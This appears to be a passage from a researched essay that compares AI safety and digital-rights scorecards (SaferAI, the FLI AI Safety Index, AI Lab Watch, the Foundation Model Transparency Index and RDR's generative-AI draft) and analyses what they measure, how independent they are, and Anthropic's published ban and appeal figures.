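The ceiling can be far above every real score because companies can do well on different criteria. If one company scores 75 on safeguards and 0 on audits, and another scores 0 and 75, each averages 37.5, but a company that copied the best of both would average 75. Similarly, in the real data, Anthropic scored 75 per cent on having an executive in charge of risk, while the median was zero, so Anthropic's provision counts fully toward the ceiling but hardly toward the median.

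| Dimension | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The gap is widest for governance, perhaps because companies in other industries have long had risk officers and auditors, and an AI developer can copy that arrangement. It is narrowest for analysis and evaluation, where Stelling and colleagues suggest that some of the methods needed may not exist yet.

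The ceiling is a generous estimate. It uses the highest of twelve scores on each criterion, so scoring a company too generously can raise the ceiling, while scoring one too harshly usually doesn't lower it. A company would also have to carry out everything it copied, at a cost no one has estimated. Still, competitors have already made these promises in public, so it is hard for a company at 18 per cent to argue that nothing more is feasible. It could in principle gain 36 of the 82 points it lacks by adopting its peers' commitments, while the other 46 are for things that no company has put in writing.

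### Shared indicators and evidence

The two ratings are not independent. The Future of Life Institute took the four indicators in the FLI Index's Safety Frameworks domain from SaferAI's four dimensions and kept their names. The grading sheets also keep SaferAI's headings and numbering, such as 1.1 for known risks and 2.1 for setting a risk tolerance. SaferAI also shared its underlying evidence on the frameworks, which the institute's staff used to prepare the sheets.

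Only the scoring is separate, since the institute's own panel alone set the grades. If both ratings put a company's framework near the top, the two results are not fully independent. An omission in SaferAI's evidence could distort both, much as American reoffending tools can agree because they all count arrests as crimes. The overlap covers only four of the FLI Index's 37 indicators, but those four make up a sixth of the overall score.

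The same evidence can still produce results that look very different. The FLI panel gave Anthropic's framework a B-, while SaferAI gave it 34 per cent. Part of the gap arises because the panel saw newer documents, but most of it probably reflects what earns full marks on each scale. The two figures don't show that the raters disagree about how good the framework is, because there is no accepted way to convert one scale into the other. The two raters do disagree about whether Meta's framework is better than Google DeepMind's.

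Zach Stein-Perlman runs a third rating, AI Lab Watch (2025), which scored seven companies in seven weighted categories as of July 2025. Risk assessment had the largest weight, at 27 per cent, followed by the prevention of "scheming", in which a model secretly works against its developers, at 21 per cent. Anthropic had the highest overall score, at 27 per cent. The site combines a broad scope like the FLI Index's with fixed weights like SaferAI's, but according to the Future of Life Institute it was last updated in September 2025. The institute used the site's list of published safety research in the Existential Safety domain, adding newer papers and companies that the site did not cover. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that supports people who report risks, helped the institute judge whistleblowing policies.

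### How much the panel can decide for itself

Anyone can recalculate an RDR score from the published answers, but they can't recalculate a grade from the FLI panel because the experts choose their own weights and the Future of Life Institute keeps their individual grades confidential. The institute publishes the evidence and some of the experts' comments, but not how the experts turned that evidence into grades.

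Reviewers may have unevenly applied one of the July edition's two new indicators, military use of AI. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all reversed earlier bans on military work, and that xAI and Mistral were also seeking defence contracts. But the institute says the reviewers explicitly weighed military use only for Anthropic, which they criticised for "questionable military engagements". Some reviewers may have considered it for the other companies without writing it down. If they did not, Anthropic lost points for military work while its competitors did not.

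Anthropic's framework grade is also hard to interpret. It rose from C+ in December 2025 to B- in July 2026, although one reviewer wrote in the July edition that Anthropic's retreat on pausing had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. The rise may be justified, because Anthropic had published a second framework document between those dates to comply with new laws, and the panel thought its frameworks the most detailed of all. But a reader can't tell how much the new document raised the grade or how much the retreat lowered it.

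Experts also differ over how to interpret a company's silence. For some lower-ranked companies, certain reviewers found "not much to evaluate" on whistleblowing, while others noted that there were no reports of retaliation either. RDR avoids this problem because, by rule, a company that discloses nothing on a topic scores zero on it.

The Future of Life Institute defends discretion because it lets specialists emphasise what they think most important, though it concedes that there is "an inherent tension" between discretion and consistency. The defence has some force, since a checklist gives the same credit for a feature whether or not it matters in a particular case. The panel noticed that Meta has a decent whistleblowing policy on paper but also enforces a non-disparagement agreement, which a formula could have missed. The case for keeping individual grades secret is weaker, because the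 institute could keep the experts anonymous and still publish the spread of their grades for each company. That would show whether a gap of a few hundredths means anything. Without it, small differences in the FLI Index are best ignored, especially between editions, since the July panel had a new member and Current Harms had gone from seven indicators to nine.

### Taking companies at their word

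Both publishers depend heavily on what companies say about themselves. The Future of Life Institute admits that it cannot verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful, which it calls "a significant limitation given the high stakes involved". For the indicator on the promises made in Seoul, the grading sheet lists Anthropic's framework as "substantially implemented", based on Anthropic's own survey answer, and OpenAI's as still in progress. A company that describes its progress frankly could easily look worse on this indicator than one that describes it optimistically.

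The institute responds partly by avoiding questions it can't settle. It does not grade how much companies invest in protecting their model weights, the files that contain a trained model, because companies rarely disclose it. This makes the scores more reliable but leaves out something important. The institute also uses evidence that companies do not control, which can reveal harms that their published policies would not. Four of the nine indicators in Current Harms rely on outside benchmarks, and another covers reported incidents. xAI failed that domain after reports that people had used its Grok chatbot to make sexual images of others, including minors.

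Benchmarks have limits too. They do not cover, for example, what long conversations with a chatbot may do to a vulnerable person. One reviewer told the Future of Life Institute that the domain was "not a fully representative assessment of current harm", and the institute agrees that good results should count as a minimum. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions business readers that the scores do not certify the safety of individual models in use.

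SaferAI has no evidence of this sort because it looks only at the framework. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they may underrate companies that do more than they write down and overrate companies that do less. They reply that the criteria cover only practices that companies ought to document publicly, so a low score means that the framework, taken at face value, probably describes inadequate risk management. This is a fair answer to a company that complains that its unpublished safeguards were not counted, but it does not address the overrating of companies that break their promises.

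A framework can also describe the right process and get the substance wrong. A company could earn points for setting a threshold for dangerous capabilities that is too high to catch them in time, or for committing to an outside audit and then hiring an auditor who lacks the expertise. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect either problem. RDR has the same weakness when it gives credit for a clearly explained rule regardless of its content. On this point, SaferAI's checklist has more in common with a digital-rights index than with the FLI panel, whose members are free to say that a plan is bad. One member called Anthropic's plan for extreme risks "sensible but entirely inadequate".

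### A standard from aviation and nuclear power

SaferAI derived its criteria from a framework by Siméon Campos and colleagues, who adapted risk management from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Those industries developed their practices over decades and learned from accidents, while AI developers so far have no catastrophic accidents to learn from. It could seem unfair to fail a young industry by that standard.

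Stelling and colleagues accept part of this. They call the benchmark aspirational and say that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They chose it anyway because regulators, investors and the public may expect a safety framework to offer the same kind of assurance as its counterparts elsewhere. The law is moving in that direction, since under California's SB 53 a company can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although it is still unclear what counts as a violation. The lack of accidents can also support a demanding standard, because developers may not get the chance to learn from an irreversible catastrophe.

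The results partly support the complaint that the standard is out of reach. If missing data were the whole problem, companies should do worst where the borrowed practice depends on that data, and better elsewhere. The peer ceiling is indeed lowest for risk analysis. But companies also did badly on risk tolerance, where a scenario in plain words is enough and no data is needed. Internal audit needs no accident statistics either, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on it.

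The complaint is fairer as a warning about how to read the percentages. Anthropic's score of 34 means that one document earned about a third of the available points when compared with an ideal that no AI company has met. It does not mean that the company is a third of the way to being safe, or that it has done a third of what it should. The scores are more useful for comparing frameworks with one another, or for finding the subjects on which every company is weak.

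### Publishers with a stake in the result

Two of the FLI Index's indicators concern the activities and aims of its publisher, the Future of Life Institute. One records whether a company answered the institute's survey. The other records whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. The institute argues that endorsing the statement publicly commits a company to restraint, especially if its leaders sign. Z.ai's chief executive signed, but at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, a few staff members signed and no leaders did.

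Answering the survey and signing the statement are both doubtful measures of how a company manages risk. A survey answer may contain valuable information, but the panel already counts that under the relevant indicators, so the company gets credit for the content and again for replying. Signing the statement shows support for a ban, a policy that a developer could favor or oppose whatever the quality of its safeguards. Z.ai has published no safety framework.

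These two indicators probably have little effect on the scores. If an expert weighted the ten Information Sharing indicators equally, raising one of the two from an F to an A would add about 0.07 to a company's overall score, and raising both would add about 0.13. That could not close the gap between the leading companies and the rest, but it could change the order of companies with similar scores. Z.ai, which answered the survey, finished 0.01 ahead of Alibaba Cloud, which did not answer it and whose leaders had not signed the statement either. Because the weights are secret, we can't tell whether the two indicators made the difference. The institute would lose very little by dropping both.

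A wider worry is that the Future of Life Institute campaigns on the subject it grades. In the press release for the July edition, its chair, Max Tegmark, said that "AI companies are sprinting toward a cliff" (quoted in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). The institute answers that the grades come from seven experts, whom it says it chose for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. That protects the grades from direct interference, but the institute still picks the indicators, prepares the evidence and selects the panel. Some panellists are campaigners themselves. Sneha Revanur founded Encode, an advocacy group, and David Krueger, who initiated a well-known public statement on the risk of extinction from AI, called the companies' lack of progress "scandalous" in a comment published with the index. The institute prints the panellists'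 names and affiliations beside the results, so readers can judge for themselves. A panel with milder views might well have given higher grades, though it would not necessarily have ranked the companies differently.

SaferAI has a different kind of tie to a company it rates. It helped G42 write its safety framework, and G42 then came third of twelve, with 24 per cent, ahead of Meta, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Stelling and colleagues disclose this in a footnote and publish their reasons for each of G42's scores. Readers can therefore check for favouritism fairly easily, but G42 still had the advantage of help from people who knew what SaferAI looks for in a framework.

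## Whether transparency is the quality they share

Both kinds of scorecard get most of their evidence from documents that companies publish. This suggests a simple argument that the two are compatible:

1. Digital-rights indices and frontier safety ratings both score mainly what companies publish.
2. What a company publishes shows how open it is.
3. So both kinds of scorecard measure openness.

If the argument is right, a rights index measures how open a company is about its rules, and a safety rating measures how open it is about its risks. But the two scores should roughly agree only if companies willing to explain their rules are usually willing to explain their risks. If the two kinds of openness are unrelated, both scorecards could measure "openness" and still measure different things.

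### What each publisher accepts as evidence

| Evidence | RDR Index | SaferAI ratings | FLI Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's published policies | Yes | Only its safety framework | Yes |
| Its answers to the publisher's questions | Only if a public document supports them | No | Yes |
| Outsiders' tests of its models | No | No | Yes |
| Reported incidents and journalism | No | No | Yes |

RDR and SaferAI score only what companies publish, so they fit the argument exactly. The FLI Index fits it roughly, because six of its 37 indicators depend mainly on evidence that companies do not write themselves: four sets of benchmark results, the record of safety incidents, and the treatment of employees who raise concerns. If an expert weighted the indicators within each domain equally, those six would make up about 13 per cent of the overall score.

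Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud earned marks without publishing much. Neither has a safety framework, and according to the Future of Life Institute, their ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own leadership on safety. But published documents are the main evidence in all three scorecards, so the first step of the argument is close enough to true.

### Judging a company by its documents

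The inference that ratings measure openness because they score documents is much weaker. History and chemistry examiners both read what candidates wrote, but neither exam measures handwriting. Similarly, a rater can read a policy to judge its quality rather than the company's openness.

SaferAI's ratings measure more than transparency. All twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues scored had published a framework, so all were open in that basic sense, but their scores ranged from 34 per cent for Anthropic to 8 per cent for Cohere, a Canadian developer. Some of that gap reflects how much detail each company gave, which is a kind of openness, but some reflects how much each company promised. For example, a promise that the company "may consider" pausing discloses its position as fully as a promise that it "will" pause, but earns a lower score.

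The FLI panel also criticises practices that companies have disclosed, even where a measure of openness alone would give them credit for the disclosure. OpenAI's framework allows the company's leaders to override its Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that reviews risks, and the Future of Life Institute wants that power removed. OpenAI is also the only company to have disclosed how its outside testing relates to its own use of a new model. It reported that the outside testers finished only after a period of broad use inside the company, and the institute lists this among the industry's weaknesses.

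RDR comes closest to measuring openness, since many of its elements give credit for clearly explaining almost any practice. But some elements require a particular practice, such as human review of appeals.

A company that does more than it discloses will probably lose points on both digital-rights indices and AI safety ratings. The Future of Life Institute concedes that it is difficult to tell poor transparency from poor strategy and implementation. Openness therefore affects the safety ratings even though they are meant to measure something else, and this alone could make the two kinds of scorecard agree.

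### An index of disclosure alone

The Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI) aims to measure openness itself. It covers foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and many other products. Researchers at Stanford and other American universities have published three editions since October 2023. The latest, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions. Of these, 34 concern what went into a model, such as training data and computing power, 30 concern the model itself, and 36 concern its use after release.

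Each question is worth one point, and a partial answer earns nothing. The *Anthropic Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), records the results answer by answer. Anthropic earned a point for naming its web crawler and explaining how website owners can keep it out. It earned nothing on the working conditions of the people who produce its training data because it did not disclose their pay, although it had published standards for their wellbeing. On RDR's scale, a partial answer like that could have earned 50 out of 100.

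The FMTI and RDR also differ in how they score a company that is barred from disclosing information. On the FMTI, the company can generally earn the point by stating that a contract forbids disclosure, whereas RDR withholds credit even when a law forbids it. Although both set out to measure disclosure, they can therefore give opposite scores for much the same nondisclosure.

Seven companies wrote reports that answered the questions. For the other six, Wan and colleagues searched the companies' official documents with help from an AI agent. Two researchers then scored each of the 1,300 answers independently and agreed on 89 per cent of them. Companies could respond to their draft scores with clarifications or new disclosures, and these responses raised the average score by almost ten points. Under RDR's rules, anything a company first published at that stage would have been too late to count.

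Even finding the public documents was difficult. On an average of 13 questions per company, the AI agent found relevant material that the human team had missed, and on an average of eight it missed material that the team had found. A public document that specialists overlook after weeks of work does little to make a company transparent.

In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), IBM scored 95, the highest score in the index's history. xAI and Midjourney, which makes an image generator, each scored 14. The average fell 17 points, from 58 in 2024 to 41, according to the project's summary page.

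Most of that fall comes from a change in the companies covered. About half of the 17 points came from four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI), which averaged 21.5 against 49 for the other nine. Those nine, which were in both editions, fell by only five or six points on average. Among them, Writer rose by 16 points and IBM by 31, while Meta fell by 29 and Mistral by 37. Only nine of the 100 questions stayed the same, 55 were new, and the researchers made several others stricter, so not all of the nine companies' average fall reflects a loss of openness.

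Some companies did become less open. OpenAI no longer discloses which company provides its computing power. For the 2024 edition, it described how staff and software detect misuse and how it warns, suspends and bans users. A year later, Wan and colleagues found little about this in the system card for its o3 model except a statement that the model can refuse to generate an image that may break the rules.

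A digital-rights index would record an example like that, and the FMTI covers both digital rights and AI safety. It includes questions on how a developer enforces its rules for users and whether it publishes enforcement statistics, which the researchers based partly on social media platforms' own reporting. It also covers risk thresholds, outside testing before release and whistleblower protection. In 2025, however, the researchers added the question on enforcement statistics and dropped those on whether a company justifies its enforcement decisions and lets users appeal, so a developer can now get full marks for its usage policy without telling banned users how to appeal.

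### Are companies that explain their rules also open about risk?

The FMTI covers both subjects with one method, so it offers a rough test of whether openness is a single quality. The table gives the percentage of questions each company satisfied on four topics. "Rules for users" covers acceptable-use policies and their enforcement. "Risks" covers which dangers the developer considered and who tested for them. "Safeguards" covers the protections the developer built into the model. These three topics have five questions each, and the fourth, computing power, has nine.

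| Company | Wrote its own report | Overall score | Rules for users | Risks | Safeguards | Computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 95 | 80% | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Writer | Yes | 72 | 80% | 40% | 40% | 100% |
| AI21 Labs | Yes | 66 | 80% | 60% | 60% | 22% |
| Anthropic | No | 46 | 100% | 60% | 80% | 0% |
| Google | Yes | 41 | 80% | 20% | 40% | 11% |
| Amazon | Yes | 39 | 80% | 40% | 60% | 11% |
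| OpenAI | Yes | 35 | 60% | 60% | 80% | 0% |
| DeepSeek | No | 32 | 60% | 20% | 20% | 44% |
| Meta | Yes | 31 | 40% | 20% | 0% | 22% |
| Alibaba | No | 26 | 60% | 0% | 0% | 11% |
| Mistral | No | 18 | 60% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| Midjourney | No | 14 | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| xAI | No | 14 | 60% | 0% | 0% | 11% |

The two kinds of openness appear at first to be correlated. The rank correlation, which compares the order of the companies rather than their exact scores, is 0.63 between rules and risks and 0.73 between rules and safeguards. Excluding IBM, which has an exceptional score, only lowers the correlation between rules and risks to 0.60.

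But the pattern nearly disappears among the seven companies that wrote their own reports, where the correlation with rules is only 0.25 for risks and 0.21 for safeguards. Much of the link in the full table therefore comes from the difference between companies that took part and those that did not. Five of the six that did not have the same score on rules and little or nothing on risks, while the sixth, Anthropic, scores well on both.

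The two safety topics, risks and safeguards, correlate much more closely, at 0.91 across all 13 companies and 0.90 among the seven that wrote reports. By Campbell and Fiske's test, this is roughly the pattern we would expect if openness about safety and openness about rules were different things.

The result is tentative because it rests on only seven companies and a coarse measure of rules. Every company satisfies the two questions about which uses and users it permits, so all the differences come from the other three, and five of the seven companies that wrote reports have the same score. A finer measure might show a stronger link. The five questions also leave out appeals and government demands, which are central to RDR.

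Disclosure about computing power is clearer evidence that transparency is not a single quality. Its correlation with disclosure about safeguards is almost zero (0.02), whereas a general habit of openness would make the two rise together. OpenAI and Anthropic are among the most open about safeguards but disclose none of the information about computing power, while DeepSeek is fairly open about computing power and discloses little about safeguards.

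Companies seem to choose what to disclose topic by topic, partly based on who is asking. Wan and colleagues suggest that developers withhold information about computing power because they consider it a competitive advantage, and about training data because of copyright lawsuits. The three highest-scoring companies sell mainly to businesses, which take on some of a model's risks when they build products with it and so have reason to ask detailed questions. A platform's users and a government safety institute want different information, and a company can satisfy one while ignoring the other.

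"Open" can also mean that a developer lets anyone download its model's weights. Mistral told Axios that the FLI Index penalises open-weight developers like itself, and that models open to independent scrutiny are a check on a few companies deciding privately what is safe. In the FMTI, however, developers of open-weight models did not always disclose much about their practices. IBM and AI21 Labs, whose main models are open-weight, averaged about 81, while Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, whose main models were also open-weight, averaged about 30. Mistral scored 18, for a model whose weights it had not released. The scores show that releasing weights and explaining practices are separate decisions, though they don't resolve Mistral's argument about who should control a model's safeguards.

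### Points for filling in the form

Companies that wrote their own FMTI reports averaged 54 points, and the others averaged 25. Wan and colleagues think this is mainly because a company writing its own report can disclose information that no outsider could have found. This matters most for questions about training data and computing power. On 59 per cent of the questions about what goes into a model, only companies that had written their own reports scored any points.

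Companies that declined to write reports may also be less open in general. To check this, the researchers looked at six questions that a company can satisfy only by publishing something anyone could find, such as terms of use or a log of changes to the model. Companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 out of 6 on these questions, and the others averaged 3.5. The companies that wrote reports therefore do seem more open, but they scored only about a third higher on these questions, compared with more than twice as high overall. The rest of the gap probably comes largely from the reports themselves.

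An FMTI score depends partly on whether a company cooperated with the FMTI. Companies' replies can also affect their scores in RDR and the FLI Index. If the same companies tend to cooperate with every publisher, their cooperation could make the rankings agree even if companies' handling of rights is unrelated to their handling of risks.

Asking companies directly can also bring out information they had but had not published. Wan and colleagues describe an earlier check by Jennifer Wang and others on American companies' promises to the White House, which included protecting model weights from theft. Of the 16 companies that made the promises, 11 had published nothing about protecting weights by the end of 2024. In the 2025 FMTI, which covers only some of the same companies, 8 of 13 disclosed their security measures, some of them for the first time. Companies that had published nothing may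 still have protected their weights, but a score based on public documents would have treated them like companies that had done nothing.

### What documents predict about conduct

Even a good measure of openness would be of limited use if companies didn't follow their published commitments. Stelling and colleagues found that safety frameworks are often worded so vaguely that it is hard to predict what a company will decide or to check afterwards whether it kept its commitments. They conclude that current frameworks may be more useful for companies' internal planning than for helping outsiders hold companies to account.

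Whistleblowing allows a more direct comparison, because the FLI Index has separate indicators for a company's policy and its track record. Anthropic and OpenAI have published policies, and Meta and Google DeepMind have published related material or described theirs in the survey. The Future of Life Institute reports that reviewers found a track record inconsistent with the policy at all of these companies except Anthropic. At Google DeepMind, for example, they pointed to complaints of retaliation. Some of the evidence consists of allegations, and large, closely watched companies attract more of them. Still, the policies clearly did not determine how the companies treated employees.

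Bad conduct can also lead a company to disclose more. In mid-2025, OpenAI was the only company in the index that had published its full whistleblowing policy. It did so only after journalists revealed highly restrictive non-disparagement clauses, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025). A measure of disclosure alone would have put OpenAI ahead of competitors that had no such scandal.

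xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card (another name for a system card) and published one about six weeks later. At the Seoul summit, xAI and other companies had promised to be publicly transparent about how they carried out their safety commitments. Soon after the release, Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, said the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but outsiders had no results to examine. The missing card therefore shows that xAI failed to disclose on time, but not that it skipped the tests.

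A scorecard's wording and cut-off date determine whether such a delay affects the score. If a scorecard only checked whether a model card existed, Grok 4 would have failed in July and passed in September. A stricter question in the FMTI gives credit only if a developer tests for risks before release and publishes the results at release. Of the 13 companies, only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI met that standard for the models that Wan and colleagues assessed. The xAI model they assessed was the earlier Grok 3.

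Anthropic once committed to pausing if its models came too close to its red lines, whatever its competitors did. The third version of its framework commits it only to considering a pause, depending on what competitors do. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI's updated framework also leaves room to adjust its requirements in response to competitors, Google DeepMind has in effect voided the pause commitments in its earlier versions, and Meta has retreated as well.

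A measure of disclosure could miss all of this, because the companies changed their commitments but published the new frameworks just as they had published the old ones. A check for broken promises would miss it too, since a company that withdraws a promise before it falls due never breaks it. Somebody has to compare versions to notice the change. Stelling and colleagues found that some earlier revisions had weakened commitments without clear justification. They want companies to state a risk tolerance partly because any later loosening would then be visible.

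A company can defend the change by arguing that if it stopped alone, a less careful competitor would take the lead. That worry is reasonable, but it was just as reasonable when the companies made their original promises. If every company makes its standards depend on everyone else's, then when one weakens its standards, the others have a reason to do the same. The FLI reviewers described the result as an incentive for a collective race to the bottom.

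Some companies have since supported a joint pause. Within days of each other, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed having the option to slow or pause development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause. But the proposals depend on well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at once on terms others can verify. The Future of Life Institute objects that the proposals don't specify what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide. A rater has even less to score in these statements than in the frameworks.

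The institute compared public statements by Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI with the companies' commercial conduct and lobbying, and concluded that stated commitments are "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". This judgement rests on a handful of prominent cases, so it does not establish how often companies depart from what they publish. The finding is still awkward for any rating based mainly on documents, including the institute's own.

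The comparable evidence on platforms also consists of individual cases, such as X's record on government demands. In 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Facebook had exempted millions of prominent users from some of its enforcement while telling the public that its rules applied to everyone. An internal review had already warned that the company was not doing what it said it did. Outsiders learned of the exemptions from leaked documents, which RDR does not count as evidence of a company's policy. In 2022 Twitter paid $150 million to settle US government charges that it had asked users for phone numbers and email addresses to protect their accounts and then used them to target advertising.

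## What AI companies disclose about bans, appeals and government requests

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has a score from Ranking Digital Rights (RDR), whose *Data Explorer* lists the 14 companies in the 2025 edition. RDR did draft questions in 2023 for companies that offer chatbots and image generators, and both developers now publish some of the figures it wanted. Anthropic publishes counts of bans and appeals, and both companies report government requests for user data.

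### RDR's draft standards for generative AI

RDR published a first set of standards in June 2023. Rogoff, Crabbe-Field and Nabors, in *Introducing RDR’s Preliminary Standards for Generative AI*, explained that they apply to services the public can use directly, such as ChatGPT, and not to the underlying models. A company that builds its service on another company's model must show that it checked the model first. Ranking Digital Rights' *Preliminary Standards for Generative AI* has five categories:

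- Model: which model the service uses, how the company has modified it, its known biases, audits, consent for the use of personal data in training, and how the service makes money.
- Accountability: human-rights assessments, complaints, contact with the people affected, and a way for users to report bad behaviour by the model.
- Policy enforcement: what users may not do, how they can appeal against restrictions on their accounts, and how often the company enforces its rules.
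- User privacy: what the company collects, how far users control it, and what access governments have to it.
- Security: protection against attacks, fair treatment of researchers who report flaws, and what happens after a data breach.

By October 2023 Ranking Digital Rights (RDR) had turned these standards into 17 draft indicators with 64 elements, eight of which apply only to companies using someone else's model. Its *Call for Feedback* (2023) includes no new indicators on user privacy, because RDR thought its existing 58 already covered the subject. RDR planned to score each service on the new indicators and some of the old ones, averaging full, partial and zero credit much as it does in its main index.

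RDR's most unusual demand was that AI companies publish how many prompts they refused, as social media platforms already did for the posts they removed. An early draft also asked for a way to appeal each refusal. RDR dropped this, reasoning that losing an account harms a person's freedom of expression far more than having one prompt refused by mistake.

The standards leave out catastrophic risk on purpose. Rogoff and colleagues accepted that a threat to humanity's existence was not completely far-fetched, but thought it drew too much attention away from the harm AI already does, especially to marginalised people. None of the 64 elements covers whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or escape its developer's control. One element gives credit for red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, but only if the testers look at subjects such as privacy,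 bias or security.

RDR also tried to ask for things that companies could achieve. It asked experts whether an ambitious company could meet the draft's requirements within two years, and it relaxed its usual demand for opt-in consent for models trained on data collected from the public web. On one element, a company can earn full credit if the model's developer clearly explains why it could not ask for consent. SaferAI measures companies against a standard that its researchers call aspirational, so a score of 50 per cent on RDR's draft would not have meant the same as 50 per cent on SaferAI's checklist.

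### The scorecard that RDR announced

Ranking Digital Rights (RDR) appears never to have published the Generative AI Accountability Scorecard that it promised in June 2023 for late that year. In July 2023, RDR's *Provide Feedback on RDR’s Draft Generative AI Accountability Indicators* (2023) said the scorecard would come out "soon", and the October draft still gave the date as fall 2023. In December 2026, RDR's *News* listed a project on virtual private networks and a report on surveillance at the World Cup, but no generative-AI scorecard. The generative-AI programme that RDR announced in April 2026 is described as new, with no mention of the earlier plan.

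The draft is therefore a list of questions without official answers. It is still the best available standard for this purpose, because RDR wrote it with ChatGPT in mind and published the scoring guidance with the questions.

### Anthropic's bans and appeals

Anthropic's counts of banned accounts begin with the second half of 2024, for which it reported 1.1 million (Anthropic, 2025). The number fell to 690,000 in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025), then rose to 1.45 million in the second half of 2025 and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026).

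Two rates follow from the figures for 2026:

share of bans appealed = 398,000 appeals ÷ 11.4 million bans = 3.5%

share of appeals that succeeded = 42,000 reversals ÷ 398,000 appeals = 10.6%

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Share of bans appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% |
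| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% |

Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, and appeals rose at nearly the same pace. Reversals rose about 25-fold, so an appeal was roughly three times as likely to succeed as six months earlier.

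The success rates are approximate, because Anthropic may not decide a June appeal until July. A backlog would make the true rate higher than 10.6 per cent, since some of the 398,000 appeals would still be undecided. Anthropic warns on its appeals help page that replies are taking longer than normal, but the notice is undated and may concern a different period.

Anthropic also changed how it describes the figures. Its first two reports mentioned only violations of its Usage Policy. The report on late 2025 and later ones added violations of its terms of service and of its policy on supported regions, which lists the countries where people may use Claude. If the new wording reflects a wider count, it partly explains the rise from 690,000 to 1.45 million. It can't explain the much larger jump in 2026, because the wording then stayed the same.

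### What the ban counts leave out

Anthropic does not say why it banned the 11.4 million accounts. Its help page lists three broad grounds for bans: repeated violations of the Usage Policy, creating an account from an unsupported location, and violations of the terms of service. The published total combines all three, so it counts bans for trying to write malware together with bans for signing up from the wrong country. Anthropic does break down its child-safety reports, separating images that matched a database of known abuse material from images that a classifier flagged as new. Users would learn far more from a similar breakdown of bans than from the total.

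Part of the increase may come from a crackdown on users in China, where "transfer station" services relay requests through overseas Claude accounts. Responding to a report about these services, which The Free Press Journal covered, Anthropic said that it continuously detects and bans accounts that break its regional rules. A single service could run many accounts, so the number of people affected could be well below 11.4 million. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much of the increase comes from such a crackdown.

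Some of the accounts belonged to paying customers. Anthropic disclosed in the prospectus for its stock market listing that 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to have broken its usage policy or commercial terms, according to TMTPost's *Claude封号简史*, an October 2026 history of Claude bans. TMTPost puts that revenue at between $1.65 billion and $2.31 billion.

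The same article shows how hard it can be to say whether a ban was a mistake. A user in mainland China, where Anthropic does not offer Claude, had used an account for more than a year and expected to lose it because of their location. Anthropic instead banned the account because its system classified the user as under 18. If the user was an adult, the stated reason was wrong, but Anthropic could have closed the account under its regional policy anyway. An auditor would then count the ban as an error only if they checked the stated reason and not just the outcome.

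Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned* (2026) covers a different complaint, from users who said in October 2026 that Anthropic had blocked their accounts after they verified their identity with Russian documents. A passport shows nationality, not location, and the difference matters to Russians who live abroad. If the users are right about the cause, a breakdown of bans by rule might show how common such bans are, but only if Anthropic separated them from other regional violations.

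The largest gap concerns bans that nobody appealed. Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans, or 0.4 per cent of the total, and about 11 million were not appealed. Anthropic would have wrongly banned about 1.2 million accounts if the unappealed bans were mistaken as often as the appealed ones, and about 42,000 if none of the unappealed bans were mistaken. Both estimates assume that Anthropic decided every appeal correctly.

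The true number probably lies between the two, because people who believe they did nothing wrong have more reason to appeal than someone running a thousand spam accounts. But many innocent users may also give up, open another account or switch to a different chatbot, and Anthropic may reject some appeals it should have granted, and the published counts don't show how often either happens.

Anthropic could get a much better estimate by re-examining a random sample of unappealed bans. If reviewers found 20 mistakes in a sample of 1,000, the error rate would probably be between 1 and 3 per cent, which would mean that between 110,000 and 330,000 accounts were banned by mistake. A company could earn full marks on every question about bans and appeals in RDR's draft without providing such an estimate.

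The rise in the success rate of appeals could be a good or bad sign for users, for a related reason. Anthropic may have made more mistakes in 2026, perhaps because it relied on new ways of detecting violations, or it may have made the same share of mistakes and become more willing to correct them.

### Government requests for user data

OpenAI and Anthropic sort government requests into much the same categories. Non-content requests cover details such as a user's name, email address or payment information, while content requests cover what the user typed or uploaded and the model's responses. In emergency requests, officials ask for data without the usual legal process because someone is in danger of death or serious injury.

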